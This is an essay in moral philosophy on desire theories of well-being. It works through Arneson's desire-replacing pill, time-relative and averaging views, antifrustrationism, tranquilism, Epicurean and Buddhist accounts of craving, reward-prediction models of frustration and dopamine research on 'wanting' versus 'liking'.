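Letting the woman in the flat judge settles the matter only if her judgment stays the same. Suppose she wants a garden today, and an assistant gets her so interested in city life that by next year she is glad she never got one. Both opinions are hers, and a desire theorist has to choose between them or combine them somehow. More generally, *Prudence* (Bricker, 1980) points out that people's values change throughout their lives, so what someone counts as good at one time may conflict radically with what she counts as good at another.

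In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined an extreme case in which he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will instantly replace these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easier to satisfy, and he knows that the pill will leave him better satisfied over his lifetime. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* changes the details, so that he would leave everyone he loves and happily read about science all day, with no false beliefs about any of this.

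Suppose we could put numbers on how much he values each life:

| | Present life | Life after the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Valued by his present desires | 10 | 3 |
| Valued by the desires the pill gives him | 2 | 15 |

He should refuse the pill if we judge by his present desires, since life without it scores 10 and life with it scores 3. He should accept if we judge by the desires the pill would give him, since life with it then scores 15 and life without it scores 2. He should also accept if we judge each life by the desires he would have while living it, since life with the pill scores 15 and life without it scores 10.

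### Judging by the desires one has now

Many people would say that Arneson's present desires should decide, because they are the only ones he has. Dale Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot, supports this. Faith has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the last tests. She could instead take a pill that would make her prefer to stay on Earth as a pilot. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* considers the view that she should compare the welfare scores of the two outcomes. It points out that if she would want what she is doing equally in both, the scores are equal, so on this view she has as much reason to take the pill as to become an astronaut. Another theory defines her future good as what she would want now if she foresaw every consequence of each choice, and it favours the space programme.

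But judging by present desires makes it hard to justify growing up, since a five-year-old who followed this rule would try to keep the same desires for life. *The Desire Machine* explains that people tend to bring about what they want, so a person who stops wanting something is less likely to get it. Losing a desire is therefore nearly always bad when judged by the desires a person has now.

A defender could reply that many desires come with a condition. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives the example of a bachelor who wants to marry only if he would still favour being married afterwards. If he learns that he wouldn't, he has no reason left to marry. Most childhood wishes are probably like this, and so are most people's wishes for coffee. Ideals don't carry this condition. Someone who wants to be honest wants to be honest even in a future where he has become a contented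 liar. If Arneson's love for Sam is like an ideal, his present desires count against taking the pill but not against changing what he drinks at breakfast. This reply deals with most childhood wishes, though a twelve-year-old's sincere vow never to care about money would still bind the adult.

It is also unclear which moment the rule counts as the present. Once Arneson has taken the pill, his present desires are the new ones, and they favour it. Bykvist describes a philosopher who can either take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. If his actual preferences decide which life is better, whichever one he picks will be better, so he can't use the rule to choose. Someone who would always prefer the life he didn't choose would be in a worse position, because either choice would be a mistake under this rule.

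### Counting each desire for its own time

Richard Brandt once defended desire theory but came to think that no version of it could deal with changing desires. Heathwood reports Brandt's example of a man who has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life but, a week before the party, comes to prefer easy listening. To add up the satisfaction in this man's life, we need a single figure for how well the party satisfies him, but his preferences at different times give different figures. Brandt concluded that desire theorists have no satisfactory way to choose among them. If he is right, no one could follow the instruction "maximise the satisfaction of desires", because there is no total until someone chooses which figure to count.

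Heathwood treats this as a reason to improve the theory. On his version, often called concurrentism, a desire counts only if the person still has it when the desired thing happens. So the man should have easy listening. Concurrentism also fits a case in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (Dorsey 2011), where someone wants in 2010 to climb Mount Everest in 2012, develops an aversion to the idea in 2011, and then climbs it anyway because others force him. Getting what he wanted in 2010 doesn't seem to benefit him.

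Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, objects to a simple form of concurrentism on which the benefit of satisfying a desire depends on how strong the desire is at that moment. A driver in a rage may want to shout at another motorist more strongly than a writer has ever wanted to finish her book. On the simple view, the driver gains more from shouting than the writer gains from finishing. If the writer's interest dips just before she finishes, she also gains less than she would have if she had finished that morning. Mariqueo-Russell proposes that a desire's average strength and its duration should both matter.

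This change handles rage well, but it doesn't help with the pill. Arneson's new desires could be strong and steady for forty years. And since he would have lost his old desires, concurrentism wouldn't count anything that happened to Sam afterwards as frustrating them. The view therefore implies that removing someone's loves does them no later harm.

### Averaging over a life

We might instead weight every year of a person's adult life equally. Suppose Arneson's adult life runs from 20 to 80, and we value each possible life by averaging the values he would put on it during those years. If he never takes the pill, the average is 10. If he takes it at 40, he spends twenty years valuing that life at 3 and forty years valuing it at 15, for an average of 11, so he should take it. If he takes it at 50, the average is only 9. The break-even age is 45, but it is hard to believe that abandoning Sam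 switches from good for him to bad for him when he turns 45.

Averaging also means that desires people have outgrown can override their current ones. The man at the birthday party would get rock and roll, because fifty years count for more than one week. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* describes a similar case, in which Paul has an artist's preferences for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. An average weighted by time implies that evening classes to revive his taste for art would make him better off, even though he now sees no value in them.

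Pettigrew (2018) develops a more flexible version in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and combines their values much as a committee might combine its members' judgments. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) applies this approach to choices, such as becoming a parent, that people can expect to change what they value.

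The selves need not have equal weights. If the self created by the pill has weight w and the earlier self has weight 1 − w, the life with the pill is worth

3(1 − w) + 15w = 3 + 12w

This is more than 10 only if w is above 7/12, or about 0.58. Arneson could reasonably give less weight than that to a self he hardly recognises. But unless the weight is zero, he should still take a strong enough pill. With w at 0.1, he should refuse a pill that makes him value the new life at 15 and accept one that makes him value it at 74. Capping how strongly any self can value a life would stop this, but we would then have to justify the cap. Most of the original disagreement about the pill also becomes a disagreement about w.

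### Letting each self judge only its own life

Bykvist himself proposes valuing each life only by the attitude the person would have towards it while living it. He arranges the attitudes in a grid like the one above, so the relevant numbers lie on the diagonal. For the pill, they are 10 and 15.

His main argument is that the obvious alternative fails. It seems that if someone would prefer life A to life B whichever she led, A must be better for her. Bykvist asks us to consider these attitudes:

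| | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads B | 8 | 6 |

She prefers A in both rows, but if she leads A she feels nothing for her life, and if she leads B she favours it. Bykvist thinks B is better for her, and that how she would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant. He also shows that, with three lives, relying on steady preferences can imply that the first is better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first.

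According to Bykvist, the 6 for life B already takes into account any regret she feels in it, because it is her attitude to her life as a whole. Subtracting something for regret would count it twice.

Bykvist's argument is convincing for the cases he describes, but Arneson's isn't quite one of them. Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, and he says his proposal doesn't deal with conflicts over time or with creating new desires and satisfying them. A couple deciding whether to bring up their daughter in Oxford or in rural Sweden could use it, since she would grow into one set of attitudes or the other. Arneson already has attachments, and the pill would end them. Bykvist also assumes that the attitudes are rational, autonomous and authentic, and one could deny that desires produced by a pill meet those conditions.

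### Bare persons

Rawls called people who would give up their attachments in this way "bare persons". They rank lives by how satisfying they are, using a public ranking that everyone applies to all lives, including those with different aims. Arneson married to Sam and Arneson reading about science would be two entries in that ranking, and a bare person would move to the higher one.

Bare persons may be very satisfied, but Rawls objects that they care about each thing only until something more satisfying comes along, and it is doubtful that anyone can love a husband or a cause on those terms. Voorhoeve helps explain why. Part of being committed to something is wanting to stay committed. An artist wants to keep and develop her appreciation of art, and a good friend takes steps to keep caring about her friend. Someone who ranked his possible desires only by how easily he could satisfy them would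 have no commitments of this kind.

A maximiser can reply that people with lasting attachments usually lead more satisfying lives, so he has good reason to become someone who would refuse the pill. That is probably true of ordinary life, but it doesn't help in Arneson's case, where we assumed that the pill brings more satisfaction. The essay on replaceability concedes that if Arneson really cares more about being satisfied than about Sam and everything else in his life, he is a bare person by his own choice and wants to take the pill. On this account, the mistake is applying the ranking to people who don't share that priority.

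### Comparing a 10 with a 15

The case for the pill also depends on comparing numbers from two different sets of desires. To examine such comparisons, Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences from extended ones. A person's limited preferences rank situations while her tastes and values stay fixed, as when someone who loves fish chooses a restaurant. Her extended preferences also rank the tastes and values she might have. Two food lovers who agree about every dish may have the same limited preferences but different extended ones, because only one of them would happily swap her love of food for a love of music.

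A change in limited preferences need not cause trouble. Voorhoeve imagines a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant and then comes to prefer steak. She has wanted the most pleasant dinner all along, so she should book the steakhouse. The same may be true of the woman in the flat if she wants a garden only as a pleasant place to sit and comes to prefer a café.

Extended preferences create a problem when they change. Voorhoeve measures them on a scale where the worst combination of situation and preferences scores 0 and the best scores 1. While he has an artist's preferences, Paul gives 0.8 to being a struggling artist who still loves art, so he would be indifferent between that life and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of the best combination and a 20 percent chance of the worst. He gives only 0.3 to being a successful banker with a banker's preferences. If he became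 that banker, he would give the same life a 1.

If we value each life by the preferences Paul has in it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, but this ignores his present interest in what sort of person he becomes. If we use his present preferences throughout, his welfare falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and we go on judging the banker by values he no longer holds. If he later had the chance to become an artist again, we would have to say the change would help him, even though it would harm him by the preferences he has as a banker. Voorhoeve thinks any compromise between the two methods will have some mixture of their faults.

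The scale also doesn't measure how strongly each self cares about its life. Anyone who has the life he considers best scores 1, however mild his enthusiasm, so Paul's rise from 0.8 as an artist to 1 as a banker doesn't show that the banker cares more. Bykvist suggests measuring how much each self prefers its life to something it is indifferent about. He points out that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Such judgments may be good enough for large differences, but it is less clear that they could separate a 10 from a 15.

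If the two lives can't be compared at all, the arguments for and against the pill both fail. Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. The essay on replaceability objects that the friend's welfare would then give us no reason to stop him from swallowing it.

Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare, at least for public purposes, by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure and time with family and friends. The list would also include the conditions people need to keep or develop the values they want to have. Critics usually say that such lists don't fully respect each person's own view of what is good for them. He answers that no preference-based measure fully respects that view either once people's extended preferences can change.

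### Satisfying desires without making them

The essay on replaceability defends "preference-affecting views", which hold that we have reason to satisfy people's preferences but no reason to create preferences just to satisfy them. The idea comes from population ethics, where Jan Narveson wrote that we want the people who exist to be happy but don't mind whether additional happy people come into existence.

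One version counts only preferences that exist now, which brings back the problem of growing up. Another counts all the preferences a person will have no matter what we decide. This works better for children, because a ten-year-old will almost certainly grow into a thirty-year-old who wants to be able to read, and her parents can act on that want before she has it. Neither version counts the preferences Arneson's pill would create, so he should refuse it.

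The essay rejects the objection that Arneson is neglecting his future self, like a young man who won't save for his old age. It argues that the young man will have an old man's wants whether he saves or not, while the desires the pill would give Arneson will never exist if he refuses it, so refusing leaves nobody disappointed. Others would accept that the pill is better for him but forbid giving it to him by force, either on principle or because ignoring people's consent usually goes badly. The essay agrees that consent matters in practice, but calls it strange to have a rule against doing what is best for someone for his own sake, and denies that the pill is best for him.

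Ordinary experience offers some support. Mariqueo-Russell observes that people rarely see a self-interested reason to acquire a new desire just to fulfil it. Hardly anyone takes up stamp collecting because stamps are easy to get. But Mariqueo-Russell also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that Tolstoy had no self-interested reason to try to recover from his severe depression. A defender of preference-affecting views can say that most depressed people suffer and want the suffering to stop. That reply doesn't cover someone who has lost nearly all his desires without being in pain, and it seems wrong to be neutral about whether he ever wants anything again.

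Readers of the essay raised a related objection, that replacing desires is sometimes clearly good. Parents help their children develop new interests, and it is wise not to marry the first person one falls in love with. The author answers that children already care, or will care, about how their lives go, and that interests help them make friends and avoid boredom. A new interest also often reveals an existing disposition. If a girl is already disposed to love the cello, her parents don't create that love by giving her lessons. This is persuasive for the cello, but less so for tastes that people acquire only through years of training, because it is hard to tell whether the training revealed the taste or produced it.

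Another reader described a bisexual man who would rather be with a woman but loves the man he is with, and who would take a pill to stop wanting anything else. The author has no objection if the man already wants to be more satisfied with his life, because the pill then serves a desire he has. The same is true of the woman in the flat if she wants to stop wanting a house.

The essay also appeals to a rule of treating others as they would have us treat them. One reader asked which point in time the rule refers to. If we go by what someone wants when we act, we must ignore changes in his wants that we can foresee. If we go by what he would want over his life if we did nothing, we have no reason to warn a man who is about to eat the pill because he thinks it is a sweet, since he will spend the rest of his life glad that he ate it. The author replied that adding new preferences differs from other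 trade-offs between a person's earlier and later wants.

On a mixed view, creating satisfied desires does some good, but the gain must reach a certain threshold to justify replacing existing desires. If the threshold were a gain of 8, Arneson should refuse a pill that took him from 10 to 15 but accept one that took him to 20. The essay rejects this view too, because a large enough gain would still override what Arneson cares about.

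### How much change a person survives

Some of the essay's readers thought instead that the pill would harm Arneson by replacing him, partly or wholly, with someone else. One argued that the more someone manipulates my values, the less the future person is me, so a gain in welfare benefits me only if it outweighs that loss of identity. We can express this by multiplying the value of the new life by the share of Arneson that survives in it. If half of him survives, the 15 is worth 7.5 to him, less than the 10 he has now. The pill would benefit him only if more than two thirds of him survived. Another reader thought that none of him would survive, since the man who emerged would have Arneson's memories but nothing else that made him who he was. Giving him the pill would then be like killing him and creating someone happier.

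The essay replies that a pill could change a person's most important desire without affecting his memory, personality or intelligence. People fall in and out of love without becoming someone else. If Arneson lost only his love for Sam, nine tenths of him might survive, so the 15 would be worth 13.5. Loss of identity would then not explain what is wrong with the pill, yet many people would object to it just as strongly.

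Growing up is also a problem for this account. Very little of a five-year-old's outlook survives to thirty, yet people don't think growing up is close to dying. One reader suggested that outside manipulation typically disrupts a person's psychology more than voluntary or natural development does. When another asked why people may change their own desires through practice but not other people's, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* answers that someone who practises usually wants the change already. A child doesn't choose most of the ways she changes, so gradualness probably matters as well. But a pill could also work gradually. If it replaced one of Arneson's desires each month for ten years, he would change little from month to month but still end up leaving Sam.

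## Is a desire that never arises as good as one that is satisfied?

The pill in Arneson's case replaces the man's desires with ones that are easier to satisfy. A simpler pill could remove the desires he can't satisfy without replacing them. Most desire theorists would say that the simpler pill does him less good, because he ends up with fewer satisfied desires. But some philosophers, ancient and modern, think that a satisfied desire is no better for a person than a desire he never had. If they are right, the simpler pill does him just as much good.

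### Antifrustrationism

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) asks how good a world is if only the preferences in it matter. He argues that a satisfied preference and no preference "are equally good", other things being equal, and that a frustrated preference is worse than either. He calls this view antifrustrationism. In one of his examples, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has one more satisfied desire, but it is hard to see what good we have done her. Peter Singer had made a similar point in 1980, when he compared creating a desire to entering a debit in a ledger. Satisfying the desire only cancels the debit.

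Antifrustrationists hold that a desire of strength s is worth −s while frustrated and 0 once satisfied or gone. So they don't object to satisfying desires. The woman in the flat already wants a second bedroom, and on their view giving her one helps her exactly as much as removing the desire.

Antifrustrationists differ from other desire theorists about the value of new desires. Suppose a new desire has a strength of 10 and a 90 percent chance of being satisfied. If we subtract frustration from satisfaction in the usual way, its expected value is 9 − 1 = 8. An antifrustrationist counts only the frustration, so the expected value is −1. On the usual method, a new desire is worth having if it is more likely than not to be satisfied, whereas on Fehige's view its expected value is never above zero.

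This also separates antifrustrationism from the preference-affecting views on which Arneson need not take the pill. If he has some frustrated desires now and would have none after taking the pill, an antifrustrationist has a reason to favour it. The main reason against it would be his present wish to stay with Sam, if a wish still counts after he has lost it.

Both views give us reason to satisfy desires but not to create them, an asymmetry that *Conditional interests asymmetries and EA priorities* also defends. Promises seem to work this way. If I make a promise, I should keep it, but I have no reason to make extra promises just to keep them. But if I know I would break a promise, I have a reason not to make it.

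Kate's tree is an unusually favourable case for Fehige because nobody has much reason to care about the colour of a distant tree. If the pill instead gave her a love of the cello, and she then played every evening for forty years, it would be harder to believe that we had done nothing for her. Fehige could answer that the cello satisfies desires she already had, such as for pleasure and company. That may be true, but those earlier desires would have to account for everything she gains.

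### Thirst and relief

In *Better to Be a Renunciant*, Fink (2013) reaches a similar conclusion from Buddhist ideas. He argues that if you desire something and don't get it, you would have been better off without the desire, and if you do get it, you are no better off than if you had never desired it. He concludes that you are better off desiring nothing.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Fink compares desire to a smoker's craving. Smokers satisfy more cravings than non-smokers, but even leaving health aside, their lives are no better for it. Similarly, it is good to recover from an illness but better never to fall ill.

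One objection is that hunger makes food taste better. Diogenes is said to have put off eating and drinking to enjoy them more. Fink replies that nobody should hit his own hand with a hammer for the pleasure of feeling the pain subside, because the relief is no greater than the pain. He says the same about the relief of getting good test results after weeks of worry.

This claim is about quantities and could be false in some cases. If an hour of mild hunger lowers a diner's welfare by 2 units but raises her enjoyment of dinner from 6 to 10, she is better off by 2 units overall. Fink also allows that people can enjoy meals, music and friends without craving them first, and that these are pleasant in their own right. His argument therefore concerns felt lack, and doesn't show that a person with no cravings has everything that could be good for her.

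### Tranquilism

Antifrustrationists hold that a desire can be frustrated without the person noticing. *Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017), by contrast, presents a theory only of the value of experiences. It holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving to change it. A craving is a conscious need for something about the present experience to be different, and the stronger it is, the worse the moment.

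Gloor distinguishes cravings from goals and from desires that come from reflection, such as wanting a university degree because it serves one's plans. The woman may spend ten years wanting a bigger home, but under tranquilism only the moments when this desire troubles her count.

Gloor imagines sitting at work and longing to be at the beach, then forgetting about it a minute later when he gets into an enjoyable conversation with a colleague. He never gets to the beach, but nothing is wrong any more. He concludes that the craving was bad in itself, whatever it was for. He also cites pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain but are not bothered by it. If there is no reason to prevent such pain, then ordinary pain is bad because of the craving for it to stop. This is a good argument about pain, but it doesn't show whether pleasure adds anything to a life.

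Another of his cases is about pleasure. You are half asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning. You could have two hours of the most intense pleasure you have ever felt nearby, but you would have to walk through the cold for a minute to get there, and you would remember nothing afterwards. A hedonist would say you should go. Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay. If the cold would bother you at all, tranquilism ranks going slightly below staying, because the walk contains a craving and the two hours of pleasure add nothing to offset it. You might still go if experiencing a lot of pleasure is one of your goals, but Gloor regards that goal as optional.

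### Epicurus's three kinds of desire

Gloor traces his view partly to Epicurus, who took the goal of life to be freedom from bodily pain and mental distress. But Epicurus didn't advise people to give up every desire. Voorhoeve (2021), in *The Pleasures of Tranquillity*, explains that he divided desires into three kinds:

- natural and necessary desires are for what body and mind need, such as food, shelter, companionship and a correct view of the world;
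- natural but unnecessary desires, such as a fancy for luxuries, involve no mistake, but people can do without them;
- empty desires rest on false beliefs about the world or about what is worth pursuing, as the desires for power and fame do.

Epicurus told people to keep the necessary desires and to get rid of the empty ones by correcting the beliefs behind them. He thought they should keep an unnecessary desire only if they were sure they could easily satisfy it, or if they wouldn't mind going without. The woman's wish for adequate space for her family is probably necessary, and her wish for a garden is natural but unnecessary. Her wish to match her sister may be empty if it depends on a belief that rank would make her life better.

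Most people would have to give up a lot to follow this advice. Voorhoeve strongly wants to see all his children reach their mid-twenties. He must live to 70 to do so, and he has about a 17 percent chance of dying before then. If he couldn't stop worrying about this, an Epicurean would advise him to want only that someone close to his children supports them until that age. He would also have to drop risky projects, or pursue them as an amateur does, without caring much whether he succeeds. He could keep some desires by making them conditional on being alive. For example, he could want to spend time with friends next year if he is still alive, without wanting to stay alive in order to do so.

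The Cyrenaics, rivals of the Epicureans, mocked the painless life as "the condition of a dead man". Voorhoeve replies that a tranquil person enjoys being healthy and unafraid, takes pride in having freed himself from misery, and feels secure and in control. This is a good defence of Epicurus, who thought tranquillity was the greatest pleasure. It doesn't help Gloor, though, because tranquilism gives no value of their own to the pleasures that a tranquil person has and a dead man lacks.

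Knutsson (2019) defends a position closer to Gloor's. Epicurus distinguished the static pleasure of being untroubled from active, or "kinetic", pleasures, such as swallowing tasty food. Knutsson argues that active pleasures are always mixed with stress or dissatisfaction. He reclassifies apparent counterexamples, such as listening to music and gardening, as forms of tranquillity. But if every pleasure free of stress and dissatisfaction counts as tranquillity, no example could show that an active pleasure is better, so he needs an independent way to tell the two apart.

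### Craving and wholesome desire

The Buddha taught that suffering arises from *taṇhā*, a Pali word for craving or thirst, and ends when craving ends. *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire* distinguishes craving, the desire to get pleasant things for oneself and avoid unpleasant ones, from *chanda*, or wholesome desire, which is a wish for things to be in a good state and a readiness to help bring that about. It uses this distinction to answer people who object, as they often do, that Buddhists who wanted nothing would never do anything.

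For example, Sarah sweeps the floor because she wants the house to be clean, and she enjoys the sweeping and the result. Harry doesn't care about the house and sweeps only because his mother has promised him sweets. Without craving, Harry would stop sweeping and Sarah would continue. *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire* even argues that craving leads to inaction more often than to action, because it moves people to work only when they can't get what they want without working.

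The distinction between the two words is less neat in the older texts, where *chanda* can also refer to sensual craving. In a discourse quoted in *Desire To End Desire* (2021), a monk practising right effort "generates desire" to give up his bad qualities. But in *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, the Buddha's disciple Ānanda says that the aim of the holy life is to abandon desire. The brahmin objects that nobody can give up desire by means of desire. The word for desire in this exchange is *chanda*, as the Pali text in Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15* shows. Ānanda asks the brahmin whether he has ever wanted to walk to the park and found that the desire faded once he arrived. So the desire for liberation isn't self-defeating, because it ends when liberation is reached.

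Ānanda's answer treats even a good desire as a means, which fits the view that we lose nothing when a desire is gone. Sarah's case fits that view less well, because she takes joy in sweeping and in the clean floor, and neither joy is just relief from a lack. Fehige's count also differs from the Buddhist one in her case, because it would include a frustrated desire if her house stayed dirty, even if she felt no craving and calmly went on sweeping.

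### Expecting less

Hyvärinen (2024), in *Painful intelligence*, uses the theory of artificial agents to explain why people suffer and why Buddhist and Stoic advice might help. He thinks that computers most likely feel nothing, but that human brains process rewards in a similar way. In *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, a chapter of the book, he defines frustration as

reward loss = expected reward − obtained reward

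and sets it to zero if the agent gets more than it expected. This differs from having a frustrated desire, because it depends on what the agent predicted. A cleaning robot that expects 10 units of reward from a dusty room and gets 6 has a reward loss of 4. If it had expected 6, it would have had no loss.

A later chapter, *Overview of the causes and mechanisms*, calculates frustration by multiplying the perceived loss by the agent's certainty of it, the attention the agent gives it, and the number of times the agent goes through it, counting the event and each mental replay. Suppose the woman expected 10 from a viewing and got 4, a loss of 6. If she is certain of this, gives it half her attention and replays it three times, her frustration is 6 × 1 × 0.5 × 4 = 12. If she replayed it only once, it would be 6. An assistant that distracted her from two of the replays could therefore halve her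 frustration without changing what she wants.

The expected reward is the probability of getting something multiplied by its value, so people can lower it by lowering their estimate of either one. Suppose a man has an even chance of a prize worth 10 to him. If he judges the odds correctly, he expects 5. Half the time he gets nothing and loses the 5 he expected, so his average loss is 2.5. He could tell himself that his chance is only 20 percent. He would then expect 2 and lose 1 on average, but his belief would be false. Or he could come to value the prize at 4. His average loss would again be 1 and his beliefs would be true, but winning would also mean less to him.

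In *Reprogramming the brain to reduce suffering*, Hyvärinen argues that people overestimate how much they control. If so, lower expectations would often be more accurate as well as less painful. He also argues that raising rewards works badly because the agent soon learns to expect the higher level. This resembles the earlier model of adaptation, except that only shortfalls count.

Expectations matter even more if pleasant surprises count too. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) defines an agent's happiness as any reward above what it expected plus any good news about future rewards. Under this definition, an agent that knows its world completely has an expected happiness of zero, however rewarding that world is. This seems wrong for people, since someone who has dinner with the same friends every Friday may know just what to expect and still enjoy it.

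People can also want things they don't expect to get. The widower wants his wife back but doesn't expect to see her again. On the simple formula he has no reward loss, yet he grieves. *Summary of "Painful Intelligence"* (Hyvärinen, 2024) describes not getting what one wants and not getting what one expects as closely related, "if not the same". The widower's case suggests that they are different, and that lowering people's expectations may leave their most painful desires in place.

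In *Recapitulating and unifying interventions*, Hyvärinen discusses how far people should go in reducing their desires. An agent programmed to expect no reward would have almost no desires, which sounds like depression. He replies that hardly anyone gets that far, and that depressed people suffer because they still measure themselves against a standard they are failing to meet. People also learn from disappointment, but he thinks most of it teaches them nothing useful. He tells readers who say life would be empty without desires that a scientific theory can only predict the effects of reducing them, and that whether doing so is worthwhile depends on what each person values.

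### Pleasures nobody was waiting for

Suppose the woman is sitting contentedly at home when a neighbour starts to play the piano. She wasn't bored or wishing for music, but she loves it. Her evening seems to have got better, even though she wasn't missing anything before.

Fink can agree, since he allows for enjoyment without craving. An antifrustrationist could say that the music satisfied a standing desire for pleasant evenings. But then the music would have done her no good if she had lacked that desire, however much she enjoyed it.

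Gloor has to say that the evening was already perfect before the music began. He discusses a similar case in which one person eats pizza and another eats potatoes. Most people would choose the pizza, but someone absorbed in a plate of potatoes may want nothing else. He argues that only someone comparing the two meals from outside would find the potatoes worse, and that this comparison is irrelevant to how good the experience is. But a person can find nothing wrong with a moment without judging that nothing could be better. The woman had no complaint then, and she could still say afterwards that she was glad of the music.

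Stronger cases include holding one's newborn child for the first time or reuniting with a lost love. Gloor suggests that much of the appeal of these experiences comes from what they mean in a person's life, and that they would be much less appealing if they rested on fake memories. He accepts that a hedonist could agree with most of his description and still count happiness as better than unconsciousness.

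### A world that lacks nothing

If no state is better than the absence of craving, then dreamless sleep is as good as the happiest hour of a person's life. Gloor accepts this, and also that an empty world is in one sense better than one with many happy beings and a few who suffer. Antifrustrationism has a similar consequence. If a billion people had every desire satisfied except one man's wish for warmer tea, their world would score slightly below zero, which is the score of an empty world.

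According to tranquilism, there is nothing bad about being dead, but an antifrustrationist can say that death frustrates a person's desire to go on living. Even so, death scores better than living if her future frustrations would outweigh that desire. If the desire has a strength of 100 and the frustrations ahead of her add up to 150, she scores −100 if she dies and −150 if she lives, even if she would also have satisfied ten thousand other desires.

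Gloor replies that tranquilism is not a complete moral theory. People's goals can matter as well as their experiences, and their goals give us strong reasons not to harm those who want to live. He thinks that such reasons are harder to apply to people who don't exist yet, and that creating happy beings is never good in itself.

*Against conditional beneficence* challenges this asymmetry. Nearly everyone agrees that if a child would be miserable, this is a reason not to create her, even though she doesn't exist yet. But if her misery can count against a possible world, her flourishing can count in favour of one. A defender can answer that a miserable child would have a complaint against those who created her, while a child who never exists can't complain of missing out. This is true, but nobody is relieved if we don't create the miserable child, either. The answer works only if we already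 think that complaints matter and gratitude doesn't.

### Curiosity, love and projects

Some desires seem worth having even before they are satisfied. A woman reading a detective novel spends three hundred pages wanting to know who did it. Her desire seems to be more than a lack, because telling her the answer on the first page would not be a kindness.

Gloor can explain why this would be a mistake. He distinguishes craving from anticipation. Someone happily planning a holiday imagines something she doesn't have, but she feels no need to escape her current state. The reader's curiosity is probably like this most of the time. Fehige could say that the reader wants to find out at the end, and that she does. But on his view, this satisfied desire makes her no better off than if she had never been curious, so the book can do her good only by serving some other desire.

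Love is a harder case because it can be very painful. A father who loves his daughter wants her to be safe and happy, and some of these desires will be frustrated. If he had never loved her, he would have avoided that frustration. Epicurus thought that people need friends and can't have them without real affection, and vipassana.info points out that loving-kindness and compassion require a wholesome wish to act. Neither tradition recommends indifference. Fink would have the father care about his daughter without clinging to her, though it is hard to see how he could care about her and not be heartbroken if she died.

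Defenders of the asymmetry can also say that love and curiosity are valuable for what they lead to. The father's love protects his daughter from fear and hunger, and a scientist's curiosity may lead to a cure. Projects also keep people from being bored or lonely. So an antifrustrationist has good reason to encourage many desires, including some that will probably be frustrated. If a researcher's wish to cure a disease has a strength of 50 and only a 10 percent chance of success, her expected frustration is 45. That is small compared with the suffering a cure would prevent if it spared thousands of people.

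This reply covers most real lives, because most people's projects affect someone else. It doesn't cover a lighthouse keeper who happily spends his nights looking for comets. Suppose nobody else gains from his interest, and he would have been just as untroubled without it. On Fehige's and Gloor's views, the interest doesn't benefit him. Anyone who thinks it makes his life better has to reject the claim that a desire can at best do no harm.

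## If welfare is feeling good, does wanting less help?

Hedonists can easily explain why looking for comets is good for the lighthouse keeper, since he enjoys it. For them, only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, not whether a desire is satisfied, frustrated or absent. So they have no preference in principle between finding the woman a bigger home and helping her stop wanting one. Whichever makes her feel better over her lifetime is better for her, and we need evidence to know which that is.

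A desire can affect how she feels in several ways. Let w be how the wanting itself feels, which is negative if it hurts. Let g be the pleasure of pursuing what she wants, p her chance of getting it, and l the extra pleasure she will have if she does. For a hedonist, the desire is worth having if

w + g + pl > 0

Suppose w is −5, g is 1 and l is 6. If she has a 50 percent chance of getting the home, the total is −5 + 1 + 3 = −1, and she would be better off without the desire. If her chance is 80 percent, the total is 0.8, and she should keep it. An assistant could also leave the desire alone and make it hurt less. If w rose from −5 to −3, the desire would be worth having even at a 50 percent chance.

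Research on the brain suggests that people don't always want things in proportion to how much they would enjoy them, so a strong desire for something may not mean that they would enjoy it much.

### Rats that liked sugar but didn't want it

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed their minds. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, so researchers can estimate how much a rat likes a taste by watching its face. Berridge and his colleagues expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce the lip-licking, but the drugs had no effect.

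The researchers then used a toxin to destroy nearly all of the dopamine connections. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. But when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats seek and eat more food without showing any more liking for it.

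Robinson and Berridge use "wanting", in quotation marks, for the pull towards a reward that dopamine produces, to distinguish it from wanting in the everyday sense. A cue, such as the sight or smell of the reward, usually sets it off. "Liking" is the pleasure the reward gives. A person can feel the pull without believing the reward is worth having, and can sometimes act on the pull without noticing it.

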